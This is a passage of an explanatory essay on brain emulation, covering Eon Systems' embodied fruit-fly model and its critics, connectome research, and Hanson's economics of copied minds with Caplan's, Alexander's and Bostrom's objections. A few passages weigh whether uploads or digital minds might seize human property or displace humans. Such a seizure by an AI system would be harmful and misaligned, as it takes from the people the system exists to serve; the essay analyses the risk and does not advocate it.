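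Eon's contribution was to give this brain a body. It used NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had made from an X-ray scan of a real one. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days after the announcement, describes a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the software switches on the matching sensory neurons.
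2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and converts it into commands such as turning, walking forward, grooming or feeding.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

### The 91 per cent

Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not say what this measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon's technical post did not explain the figure either.

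The 91 per cent figure probably comes from the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of their model's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91 per cent were correct. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron would respond to sugar, or that switching it on would make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model had no body at the time, so if this is the source, the figure does not measure how well the virtual fly walks, grooms or finds food.

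Many of the predictions were also easy to get right. In the largest experiment, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This may be why Eon's launch text, as Human Progress reposted it, gives 95 per cent for the bodiless model. But 92 of the 106 types had no effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87 per cent. When Shiu and colleagues left this experiment out, the model's accuracy fell to 84 per cent.

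The model was still much better than guesswork. Only 14 of the 106 types made the proboscis extend, so a random choice of 11 would have included one or two of them rather than the model's ten. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding except when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both results. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections, sugar triggered the feeding neuron in 1 run out of 100, compared with every run on the real wiring. Andregg was therefore right that a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about behaviour, at least for feeding and grooming.

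### Joining the brain to the body

The video is much weaker evidence than the 2024 paper. In a living fly, a nerve cord in the body, similar to our spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements. FlyWire covers only the brain, so Eon generated the leg movements with NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies and Eon modified slightly. Two types of neuron in the brain model controlled steering, another set the forward speed, and a few more started grooming or feeding. A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands out of the brain.

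Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without modelling the engine. The company acknowledges that its engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body, and that the activity they fed in from a model of the fly's visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body like this can hide almost any failure in the brain. The controllers can already produce walking and grooming, so even random signals could result in fly-like behavior. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so a viewer could not tell whether the brain model was choosing anything. The foundation made these criticisms even though it promotes research on brain emulation.

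Other virtual flies support the point. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington attached the wiring of a worm to a virtual fly body. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, thought a random network might make the body walk too. He also thought Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

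The worm experiment is only partly comparable to Eon's emulation. Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, and a trained link can compensate for the wrong brain. Eon's post says people chose the links by hand, although The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning. Turaga's question applies either way, because Eon did not publish a comparison with a scrambled brain.

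Kenneth Hayworth, who wrote the 2010 plan for slicing and scanning preserved brains, had advised Eon privately. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him as saying that the company ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". In a public statement, he added that researchers have the fly's wiring but mostly lack measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. He expected a real fly upload to take years or decades more, and a human one many decades, perhaps centuries.

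Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, since the model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is slightly unfair, because the model uses the likely neurotransmitter to decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits, and the number of synapses to estimate strength, though these are crude substitutes for measurements. The model also has no hunger, arousal or hormones, so the virtual fly responds to sugar the same way however much it has eaten. Because the model's connections are fixed, it cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg said in his announcement, and a human upload with the same defect would have severe amnesia.

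Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put these criticisms to him, but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica and said that uploading comes in levels. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg is right that a copy can be more or less faithful, but if a simplified model counts as a low level of upload, Shiu had already uploaded a fly in 2024 and the upload announced in March was not the first. An upload is also a copy of a particular individual. The virtual fly had one insect's wiring and another's body, and Eon did not test whether it had kept anything the first insect had learned.

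### What the wiring contributes

In October 2026 Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used their own model to run the comparison that Eon's critics had asked for. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used a newer map of the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. The network had 172,433 neurons, each following Shiu's rule with the same values as before. The team ran it in the NeuroMechFly body without training any part of the network or its links to the body. Twenty virtual flies, which differed in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour behind walls.

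| Virtual fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number and type of connections | 5.80 | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 | 7% |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain that handles smells and learning. Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands to a successful fly's legs, then replayed them from a slightly different starting direction with the senses disconnected. The fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources. So the senses mattered, and a random network would not have done as well as the real wiring.

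But the brain's part in steering was small. A hand-written rule determined which way the fly turned by comparing the odour on its left and right. The network supplied one number to this rule, which set how attractive the odour was. In a simpler arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached none of them. When the researchers fixed the number near its normal value, the same flies reached all three, so a constant could replace thousands of neurons in this task.

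The team then tried to teach the flies to avoid an odour. They added a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when a punishment signal arrives, which is how real flies learn to avoid smells. After training, none of the 20 flies reached the source. But flies that were punished with no odour present avoided the source just as much, so the trained flies had not learned to connect the odour with the punishment. In the model, about two thirds of the mushroom body's odour-coding cells fired whether or not there was a smell, whereas in a living fly only 5 to 10 per cent respond to any one smell. The flies learned the connection only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

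### Simulation and emulation

The Santa Cruz network found almost every odour source, so it was a good simulation of a fly looking for food. But an emulation must also match the fly's internal activity, and most of the network's odour-coding cells fired constantly, unlike those in a living fly. It was therefore a poor emulation at the level of individual neurons. Nobody could have noticed this by watching the virtual fly walk, because the error affected its behaviour only when the researchers gave it a new task.

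For this reason the Carboncopies Foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by how closely its neural activity matches that of a living animal, both during a task and at rest. One test would be whether the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks its heading, behaves as it does in a real insect. Eon published no such comparison for its embodied fly. It had also said in its technical post that the work did not prove that structure alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

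Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, grade such models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the nervous system included, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to change, the detail in each neuron, the chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and the precision of timing. Eon's fly does well on wiring and on the share of neurons. It is in the middle for detail in each neuron because it treats a neuron as a single point rather than a branching cell. It is at the bottom for changing connections and chemical modulation because it has neither. On these scales, "91% accurate" would be meaningless because a model can be nearly complete in one respect and lack another entirely.

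### From worm to human

Eon told readers of The Verge that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The table shows how far research had progressed by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their findings.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recordings of activity | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half of the neurons | about ten complete maps |
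| Zebrafish larva | under 1 million | about 80% of the brain | whole brains imaged, with human checking under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | tens of thousands of neurons | complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million neurons | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny regions, in hospital patients | one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain |

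The recordings are less complete than one might assume from the percentages. Most use calcium imaging, which makes active cells glow but is usually too slow to detect individual spikes. The animals' heads are generally held still, and sessions last minutes or hours. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so there is no full record to check an emulation against, even for the worm.

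Mapping has advanced faster. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the male fly map, produced with Janelia and other partners, and called it the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and that programmers had quickly used it to play the video game *Doom*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind several such stunts and explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of them did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. A simulated fly that appeared to play a rhythm game had practised one song until it could perform it barely using its eyes. Mineault thought the nerve cord in the new map could make a big difference to simulations.

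The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money for the first worm connectome, finished in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, a human map would cost about $86 billion. The summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars and could happen within a decade. It puts a mouse project at $1 billion or more, and a human one at $10 billion or more, which would need an international effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. McGovern Institute staff at MIT cite an estimate that a complete mouse map alone is 10 to 15 years away, which makes Eon's two-year target for a working mouse brain look unrealistic.

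Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle is experimental data, not computing power. For small brains, the remedy is to record and map the same animals in much more detail. Mammals are harder because physical limits restrict how many neurons anyone can record inside a living brain. A complete recording of a human brain's activity may never be possible, but a complete map is a matter of money and engineering, because machines can slice and image a stored dead brain for years.

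This difficulty is greatest for a preserved brain, which has no activity left to record. Anyone uploading one would have to infer how each neuron behaved from its shape, connections and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning rules for doing this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can check the answers, and then applying them to mammals. The plan depends on those rules carrying over from flies to people, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

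### What neuroscientists expect

For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists before Eon's announcement, including some memory specialists. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents did not agree on which physical features matter most or how finely a scanner would have to measure them.

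The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that anyone could read a long-term memory from a still image of a brain's structure, and about the same that a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation. These odds are compatible with the stronger agreement about memory, because memories could lie in the strengths of synapses even if a preserved synapse does not reveal its strength. Shiu's model had to use synapse counts to estimate strength, which worked well for feeding but badly for the odour code in the mushroom body.

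The median respondent expected emulation to succeed in about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. The worm date is later than the one in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, although a worm has far fewer neurons than a fly. People who work on emulation may be too hopeful, or the neuroscientists may have used a stricter standard. There is reason for caution, because the worm's wiring has been available for 40 years and nobody has yet emulated it faithfully. If the median date for humans is right, most people alive today could become uploads only by having their brains preserved for decades first. The same neuroscientists thought it more likely than not that a preserved brain would be missing something essential.

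## Hanson's economy of copied minds

If researchers solved these problems and produced one working human upload, making a second would require only another computer. Software would copy the state of the upload's brain to the new machine, and the copy would have every skill the original had at that moment. Producing a human worker takes a pregnancy, a childhood, an education and training in a trade.

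The economist Robin Hanson thinks this would leave most workers earning barely enough to stay alive, as most did until a few centuries ago. Hanson, who worked on AI for nine years before he became an economist, first made the argument in 1994 and expanded it into a book in 2016. He assumes that uploads behave like people and leaves aside whether they are conscious.

### The arithmetic of copying

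If one upload copies itself every day, and every copy does the same, there are 2<sup>n</sup> uploads after *n* days. The total passes eight billion, about the number of humans alive today, after 33 days. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need 825 years to grow by the same factor.

The economy could not grow as fast as the number of uploads. If all workers were uploads and their number doubled every day, output would fall behind even if it doubled every month, which is about 180 times as fast as the world economy grows now.

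| Day | Workers | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | about 1/2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.12 | about 1/29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.26 | about 1/813 |

After ten days, output per head has fallen about 800-fold. In practice copying would stop sooner, because factories could not double the world's stock of computers every day, and few investors would pay for a copy that could not cover its running costs. If each upload initially produced a hundred times its running costs, the surplus would be gone within a week.

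Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations tend to grow until people can only just feed themselves. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, explains why this has not happened lately. Wealth per head has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, which is too short a time for evolution to favour those who want the most children. He adds that if economic growth keeps accelerating, it should soon outrun the fastest rate at which people can have babies. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. A group like that might eventually outnumber everyone else, but the world is changing too fast for this to matter yet. Copying would remove the delay, because an upload's generation could last a day and each copy would begin with exactly its parent's values.

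### Why wages would fall

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not mind whether she has copies. An investor offers to lend her the money for a second computer to run a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wage would cover the computer, the loan and some minimum standard of living. If it would, she has the same reason to accept more copies.

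Let *w(N)* be the yearly wage when *N* lawyers compete for work. Let *c* be the yearly cost of running one more copy, including interest on the loan, and let *m* be the least she would want the copy to have left over. She accepts another copy as long as

w(N) > c + m

Each copy raises *N* and pushes the wage down, so she stops when *w(N)* equals *c + m*. If *c* is $1,000 and *m* is $9,000, a wage that started at $100,000 falls to $10,000. Suppose another upload, equally skilled, wants only $1,000 left over. Her copies multiply until the wage is $2,000. By then the first lawyer's copies have lost their jobs or accepted worse terms, and human lawyers cannot feed themselves on the wage. There are far more contract lawyers than before, and most of them are copies of one person.

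Hanson's result holds even if most uploads refuse such offers, as long as a few accept and do not conspire to keep wages high. Lenders would look for capable people with the smallest *m*, because those people would be the most likely to repay. With each round of copying, *m* would shrink and wages would approach *c*, the cost of running one more copy. Hanson expects uploads to keep some leisure, because a rested worker may produce more, but only where the extra output covers the cost.

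Two other forces could hold wages up. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI's analysis of the same problem for AI workers, uses a standard equation in which output *Y* depends on labour *L*, capital *K* (such as factories and roads) and the level of technology *A*:

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

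wage = a × A × L<sup>a−1</sup> × K<sup>b</sup>

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, multiplying the number of workers by 1,000 cuts the wage by 94 per cent. But multiplying the capital by 1,000 as well restores the old wage, and better technology raises it. Epoch AI thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years, until technology nears its physical limits and land and energy run short.

This weakens the claim that wages must fall quickly, but it is consistent with the rest of Hanson's argument. Investors can profit by making another upload whenever the wage exceeds its cost, however productive uploads become. Growth can keep wages above that cost only while the supply of computers lags behind the demand for workers. The cost is also likely to fall. *Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, notes that the subsistence wage of uploads would decline with the price of computing, so their population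 would grow even faster than the economy.

A government could stop the fall in wages by limiting copies, and the few uploads could then be rich. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that this would take strong global laws and a way to check what every computer was running. In 1994 he preferred a tax on uploads and their copies, with the proceeds going to people who lost their wages. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

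### The society of *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of copied human minds. Hanson assumes that uploads, which he calls "ems" (for emulations), arrive within about a century, before AI is halfway to human ability. He also assumes that nobody succeeds in restricting copying, and that engineers can run, pause, copy and erase ems but can hardly edit them, because nobody understands the brain well enough. Hanson wanted to show what would happen if people did the least to avoid this outcome. If his assumptions held, he expected at least 30 per cent of future situations to resemble his analysis closely enough for it to be useful.

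The typical upload in this world thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Running an upload twice as fast costs about twice as much, and Hanson chose the typical speed by balancing two other considerations. Faster minds notice shorter delays, so they must live closer together. At 1,000 times human speed, uploads can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers are within about 15 kilometres of each other. Slower minds, however, would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

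The economy doubles about once a month. To a typical upload, a month feels like 83 years, so the world seems to change more slowly than ours does to us. Hanson expects the whole era to last a year or two by the calendar, or one to two thousand years for its inhabitants, before something else replaces it.

Hanson bases his estimate of the economy's doubling time partly on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. A 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Such growth would also require more workers, which factories could make in an economy of copied minds. He also bases the estimate on past accelerations in growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years since industry began. Another acceleration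 of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, finds none of this persuasive. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Caplan, 2016) argues that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, would slow the economy down. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry, and that any city that removed the obstacles might soon dominate the world. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling means overcoming new obstacles at an ever faster rate. He put the chance that uploads would cause monthly doubling at one in a million or less.

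The wage argument does not depend on rapid growth. If output in the table had not grown at all, output per head would have fallen 1,024-fold instead of 813-fold. Rapid growth is itself uncertain, because two earlier accelerations are weak evidence for a third, and a printer that copies itself still needs mines, power stations and land.

### Clans and short-lived copies

Hanson expects employers to copy only the best workers, so most uploads would descend from a few hundred people, or at most about a thousand, as exceptional as Olympic champions and Nobel Prize winners. He estimates that scanning 1,000 competing workers and finding 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds would be enough to bring almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

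All the copies of one person form a clan. Its members trust one another more than family members do today. The clan borrows money, bargains with employers and takes legal responsibility for its members. It could train one member in a new skill and then sell thousands of copies of that member, as a software company sells copies of a program. An upload could also look up how earlier copies fared in a job or a marriage before trying it.

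Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An upload makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur retires or ends when the job is done. He imagines a plumber who makes 1,000 copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The survivor remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays, although about 99 per cent of the plumber's total experience has been work.

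Hanson compares the end of a spur to the end of a party for a guest who has taken a drug that will prevent them from remembering it. Few such guests would believe they were about to die. Hanson predicts that uploads will take the same attitude to spurs, because those who do will get more work. He does not argue that they are right, and his comparison leaves out that the guest wakes up the next day in the same body, whereas the other 999 plumbers do not wake up. Moravec would say that destroying such recent copies kills nobody, but if he is wrong, 999 people die each day to give the plumber an easy life.

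Uploads become less able to learn as they age, and after a subjective century or more they have to make way for younger copies. They could afford to retire by slowing down, since an upload running at 1 per cent of its former speed needs only 1 per cent of its former income. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Book Review* (2016). If a year at normal speed costs $100, an upload with $10 in savings could invest it at 1 per cent, earn ten cents a year and run for ever at a thousandth of normal speed. It would experience about one week every twenty years, so a war might destroy its data centre before it noticed.

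### What happens to biological humans

Humans in this world would all lose their wages at about the same time. They would still own nearly everything at the start, and their investments would grow with the economy. An investment of $1,000 that doubled every month would be worth about $4 million after a year. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink while total wealth becomes enormous. He expects humans to live comfortably outside the few dense cities where the uploads work.

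Caplan had summed up an earlier version of this forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought population growth led to plenty. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* objected that the divide would instead be one of ownership, with plenty for those with capital and subsistence for those who live by their labour, as Karl Marx predicted. Many humans own little besides their ability to work. Hanson accepts that they would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some way of sharing wealth beforehand, and he expects only some places to do this.

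Even rich humans would depend on uploads to respect their property. Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners, whom younger people rarely kill or rob even though they no longer work, partly because everyone relies on the same laws and banks. In 1994 he concluded that uploads and humans should live and work together as much as possible, because revolts are more common when groups are segregated.

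But pensioners do not face a thousand years of politics every calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 per cent. That implies 100 generations a year:

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.39

At 1,000 times human speed there would be only 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk would be 18 per cent, which is still frightening. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation, but a long peace might make a revolt less likely, or more likely if the uploads forgot why they owed humans anything. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan asked him whether the calculation was wrong, and Hanson's next post, *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, did not address the question.

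### Would poor uploads live well?

Hanson thinks most of these lives would be worth living. Uploads would be poor because they would spend most of their income on hardware, but a virtual mansion costs little more to run than a virtual hut. Nobody would need to suffer hunger, disease or dirt. The uploads would also be copied from unusually productive people, who tend to be happier than others. On the total view, a vast population with modestly good lives could easily be better than our own population, but on a person-affecting view the copies' good lives are no reason to create them.

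Hanson adds that most humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago. When someone at his talk asked how uploads would come to terms with their world, he said that subsistence farmers who could not accept their lives did not last long, while the rest found a way to get along. His answer explains why the survivors of a harsh world put up with it, but it does not show that their lives are good. The uploads' own approval would not show this either. Lenders would have chosen them for their willingness to work for very little, so we should expect them to approve of their lives even if those lives contained little joy.

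Caplan's first objection is that uploads may have no experiences. He accused Hanson of quietly assuming that they do, because the book says almost nothing about biological humans. Hanson replied that he had used ordinary words for people to keep the book readable, and that little would happen to the humans anyway. Caplan found this bizarre, since on Hanson's account the humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. The economic forecasts don't depend on whether uploads are conscious, but the claim that uploads would have good lives does.

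In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short summary of his own views, Caplan expects uploads' lives to be "hard, if not hellish" if they are conscious. An owner could threaten an upload with pain or deletion, and it could not run away. Hanson had argued that slavery would bring little profit when free workers cost no more than their upkeep. He also thinks fear is a poor motive for creative work, and that the most productive people today are not driven by threats. Caplan answered that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly. He thinks slave owners often wasted labour by punishing people for missing targets they could not have met, whereas the owner of a thousand identical copies would know exactly what each could do.

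Hanson's point about profit holds only if a slave and a free worker produce the same amount. If threats made an upload work even slightly harder, competition would reward owners who used them. History might help settle how well coercion works, but Hanson's reading of it is disputed. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) says his quick survey of the literature contained false statements. Hanson's better argument that uploads would be protected is that the first scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first uploads would have to be volunteers who expected to be free. That would not protect a stolen copy. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of a person might turn it into millions of tortured slaves.

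Caplan also thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Hanson answered that the most productive people he knows are nothing like this, and challenged Caplan to check random pages of the book. Caplan selected 23 claims and judged the book about 80 per cent wrong. Hanson set aside four as misreadings or non-answers and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19. Six came from Caplan's belief that uploads would be robot-like, so the dispute is largely about which sort of person makes the best worker.

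### What competition might remove

Alexander accepts most of the book's account of how uploads would live but sees it as the beginning of something worse. He notes that drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen attention. With uploads, an employer could apply the same effects to one part of the brain, without harming a body, and restore a backup if anything went wrong. It might also control the part that produces pleasure. Alexander imagines workers who never want to think about anything except their task.

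Alexander compares this with an economy he takes from the writer Nick Land, in which automated firms trade with one another and no longer serve anyone's wishes. For example, a mine supplies a factory, which builds machines for more mines. If uploads thought only about their work, Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between their world and Land's. He concedes that happy workaholics are hard to object to on utilitarian grounds, but he wants to defend other human values even if they are provincial.

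In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses Alexander of valuing people only for their leisure. Alexander himself works full time as a psychiatrist and writes long essays in his spare time, and Hanson suspects employers would want many copies of him just as he is. Hanson argues that breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people work together. Because such traits are useful, competition would preserve much of human nature.

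This is a good answer for the first uploads, which engineers could hardly modify. It is weaker for later uploads, because competition would keep useful friendships but remove any part of life that was not economically productive. Hanson himself noted in 1994 that investors could change uploads' values with drug-like effects or torture, repeating experiments from the same starting point. He hoped ordinary human variety would make this unnecessary. In 2016 he told Alexander that he was not offering long-term assurances, and the long term could arrive soon if uploads live through a thousand years every calendar year. Bostrom has described how evolution among digital minds could even eliminate consciousness or enjoyment.

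### If the workers are AIs

Alexander also doubted that uploads would come before human-level AI. He expected engineers to build intelligence without copying a brain, just as they had built aeroplanes without copying the muscles of birds. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, which implied another two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm, so Alexander was probably right about the order.

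Much of Hanson's economics would also apply to AI. An AI is a file that can be copied, backed up and sent at the speed of light, so owners could multiply AI workers until their pay approached the cost of running them. The wage argument is simpler for AI than for uploads, because an owner does not need to find a volunteer with modest demands. Unless someone designs the AI to seek income, its *m* is zero from the start. As with uploads, biological humans would have to live on investments, gifts or government support. *The Duplicator*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that either digital people or advanced AI could lead to explosive growth in productivity.

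Epoch AI estimates the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three within a century. This could happen despite comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising and trading even with partners who are better at everything, because the gain could be smaller than the price of food. In an economy of humans alone, wages that fall below subsistence recover when workers starve. Machines that need less than a human does could keep working for wages too low to feed a person.

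Hanson's predictions about marriage, religion, careers, breaks and loyalty within clans do depend on the minds coming from people, because they rest on evidence about humans, and an AI might have none of these habits. Hanson also thinks uploads might feel grateful to humans, but we couldn't infer the same about AI workers. Caplan thinks the difference between uploads and AIs is small, because he expects employers to copy only robot-like people. The moral difference could still be large, since a poor upload might be a person with a hard life, whereas an unconscious AI that earns nothing is not poor in any morally important sense.

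### Hanson on artificial descendants

Since the book, Hanson has extended his argument to digital minds of every kind and has become more worried about human culture. He thinks rich societies have escaped the competition that used to eliminate harmful customs, and he regards falling birth rates as a sign that their cultures are drifting into danger. Digital minds that developed their own cultures would face that competition, and he expects those cultures to dominate the world.

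Hanson asks people to think of digital minds as descendants. We already accept that our biological descendants will not share all our values, and he sees no reason to be stricter with digital ones. His main condition is that they be free to develop their own culture. A digital mind with that freedom could clean houses for a subsistence wage without being a slave. Critics answer that a human brain limits how strange our biological descendants can become, while an AI has no such limit. Hanson replies that the range of values humans can adopt is already terrifying enough.

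Hanson also doubts that digital minds would soon exterminate humans, since industrial societies have not exterminated farmers, and farmers did not exterminate all foragers. But foragers survived mainly in places that farmers could not reach or did not want. Computers need land and energy too, and Epoch AI points out that a large enough population of AI workers could make food expensive to grow. Humans who owned enough capital could pay the higher price, as long as the machines' new cultures still recognised their property.

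## Bostrom's scenarios of lost flourishing

Hanson expects competition to preserve much of human nature, because rest, friendship and a wandering mind help people do good work. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers, without predicting it, what would happen if such traits stopped being useful. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution, which led from microbes to conscious and cultured people, will keep leading somewhere good. He calls this the Panglossian view, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*.

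Bostrom's first objection is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life died out before producing intelligence on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose. Anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the other planets and would look back on a long record of success. We would see the same record whether the odds were good or terrible, so the record is poor evidence about the odds. His second objection, which takes up most of the essay, is that the conditions behind past progress may not last. He sets aside sudden disasters such as asteroids and engineered plagues. In his scenarios, technology keeps improving and wealth keeps growing, while everything that makes life worth living gradually disappears.

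### The mindless outsourcers

The first scenario begins with uploads who make many copies of themselves. Researchers slowly learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the ability to do arithmetic or use language, and to connect them to parts of other minds. Companies then rent out these modules. The change happens in small steps:

1. An upload with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module, because this is cheaper than keeping the skill itself.
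2. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners. They earn more, so the standard spreads.
3. The upload rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to make decisions on the basis of its goals.
4. Some uploads prefer to keep their own abilities, like people who enjoy growing vegetables or knitting cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those who rent.

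Human-like minds may eventually disappear, leaving single modules, vast colonies of modules and other structures that no brain could have contained. Bostrom thinks the value of such a world depends on whether anyone in it is conscious. We do not usually suppose that a corporation feels anything beyond what its members feel, and we close one down without regret when it no longer benefits anybody. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a diseased module from a brain harms no one if the rest of the brain works better afterwards. A society could therefore contain structures far more intelligent than anything now alive but nobody whose welfare matters, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society".

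For Bostrom, the catastrophe would be a world with the wrong kind of machines. He is explicit that the loss would not be the replacement of biological humans by machines, since it seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. If conscious uploads with good lives replaced humanity and unconscious modules then replaced the uploads, he would consider the second change the disaster. His essay gives a reason to care which uploads prosper, but no reason to prefer humans to uploads.

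The scenario depends on modules working well when freely combined. A mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the same executive module. The most efficient bundle might then be about as large as a human mind. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to be confident of it. Human minds evolved in brains that cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with one another, and the best design could be very different without those limits.

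### All work and no fun

In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive and intense work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. They have no time for love, jokes, games, music, conversation or friendship. People enjoy these things for their own sake, and Bostrom thinks much of the meaning of human life comes from them. A taste for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that it will help anyone in the future.

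People today can indulge such tastes partly because, as Hanson also noted, evolution has had too little time to favour those who want the most children. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could, but hardly any men do. Bostrom cites a study in which women with a university education had 35 per cent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Copying would remove this freedom by driving incomes down to subsistence. Expansion into space would not prevent this for long, because even at the speed of light, the new territory colonists reached each year would grow only with the square of the time elapsed, whereas a population of copies can grow exponentially.

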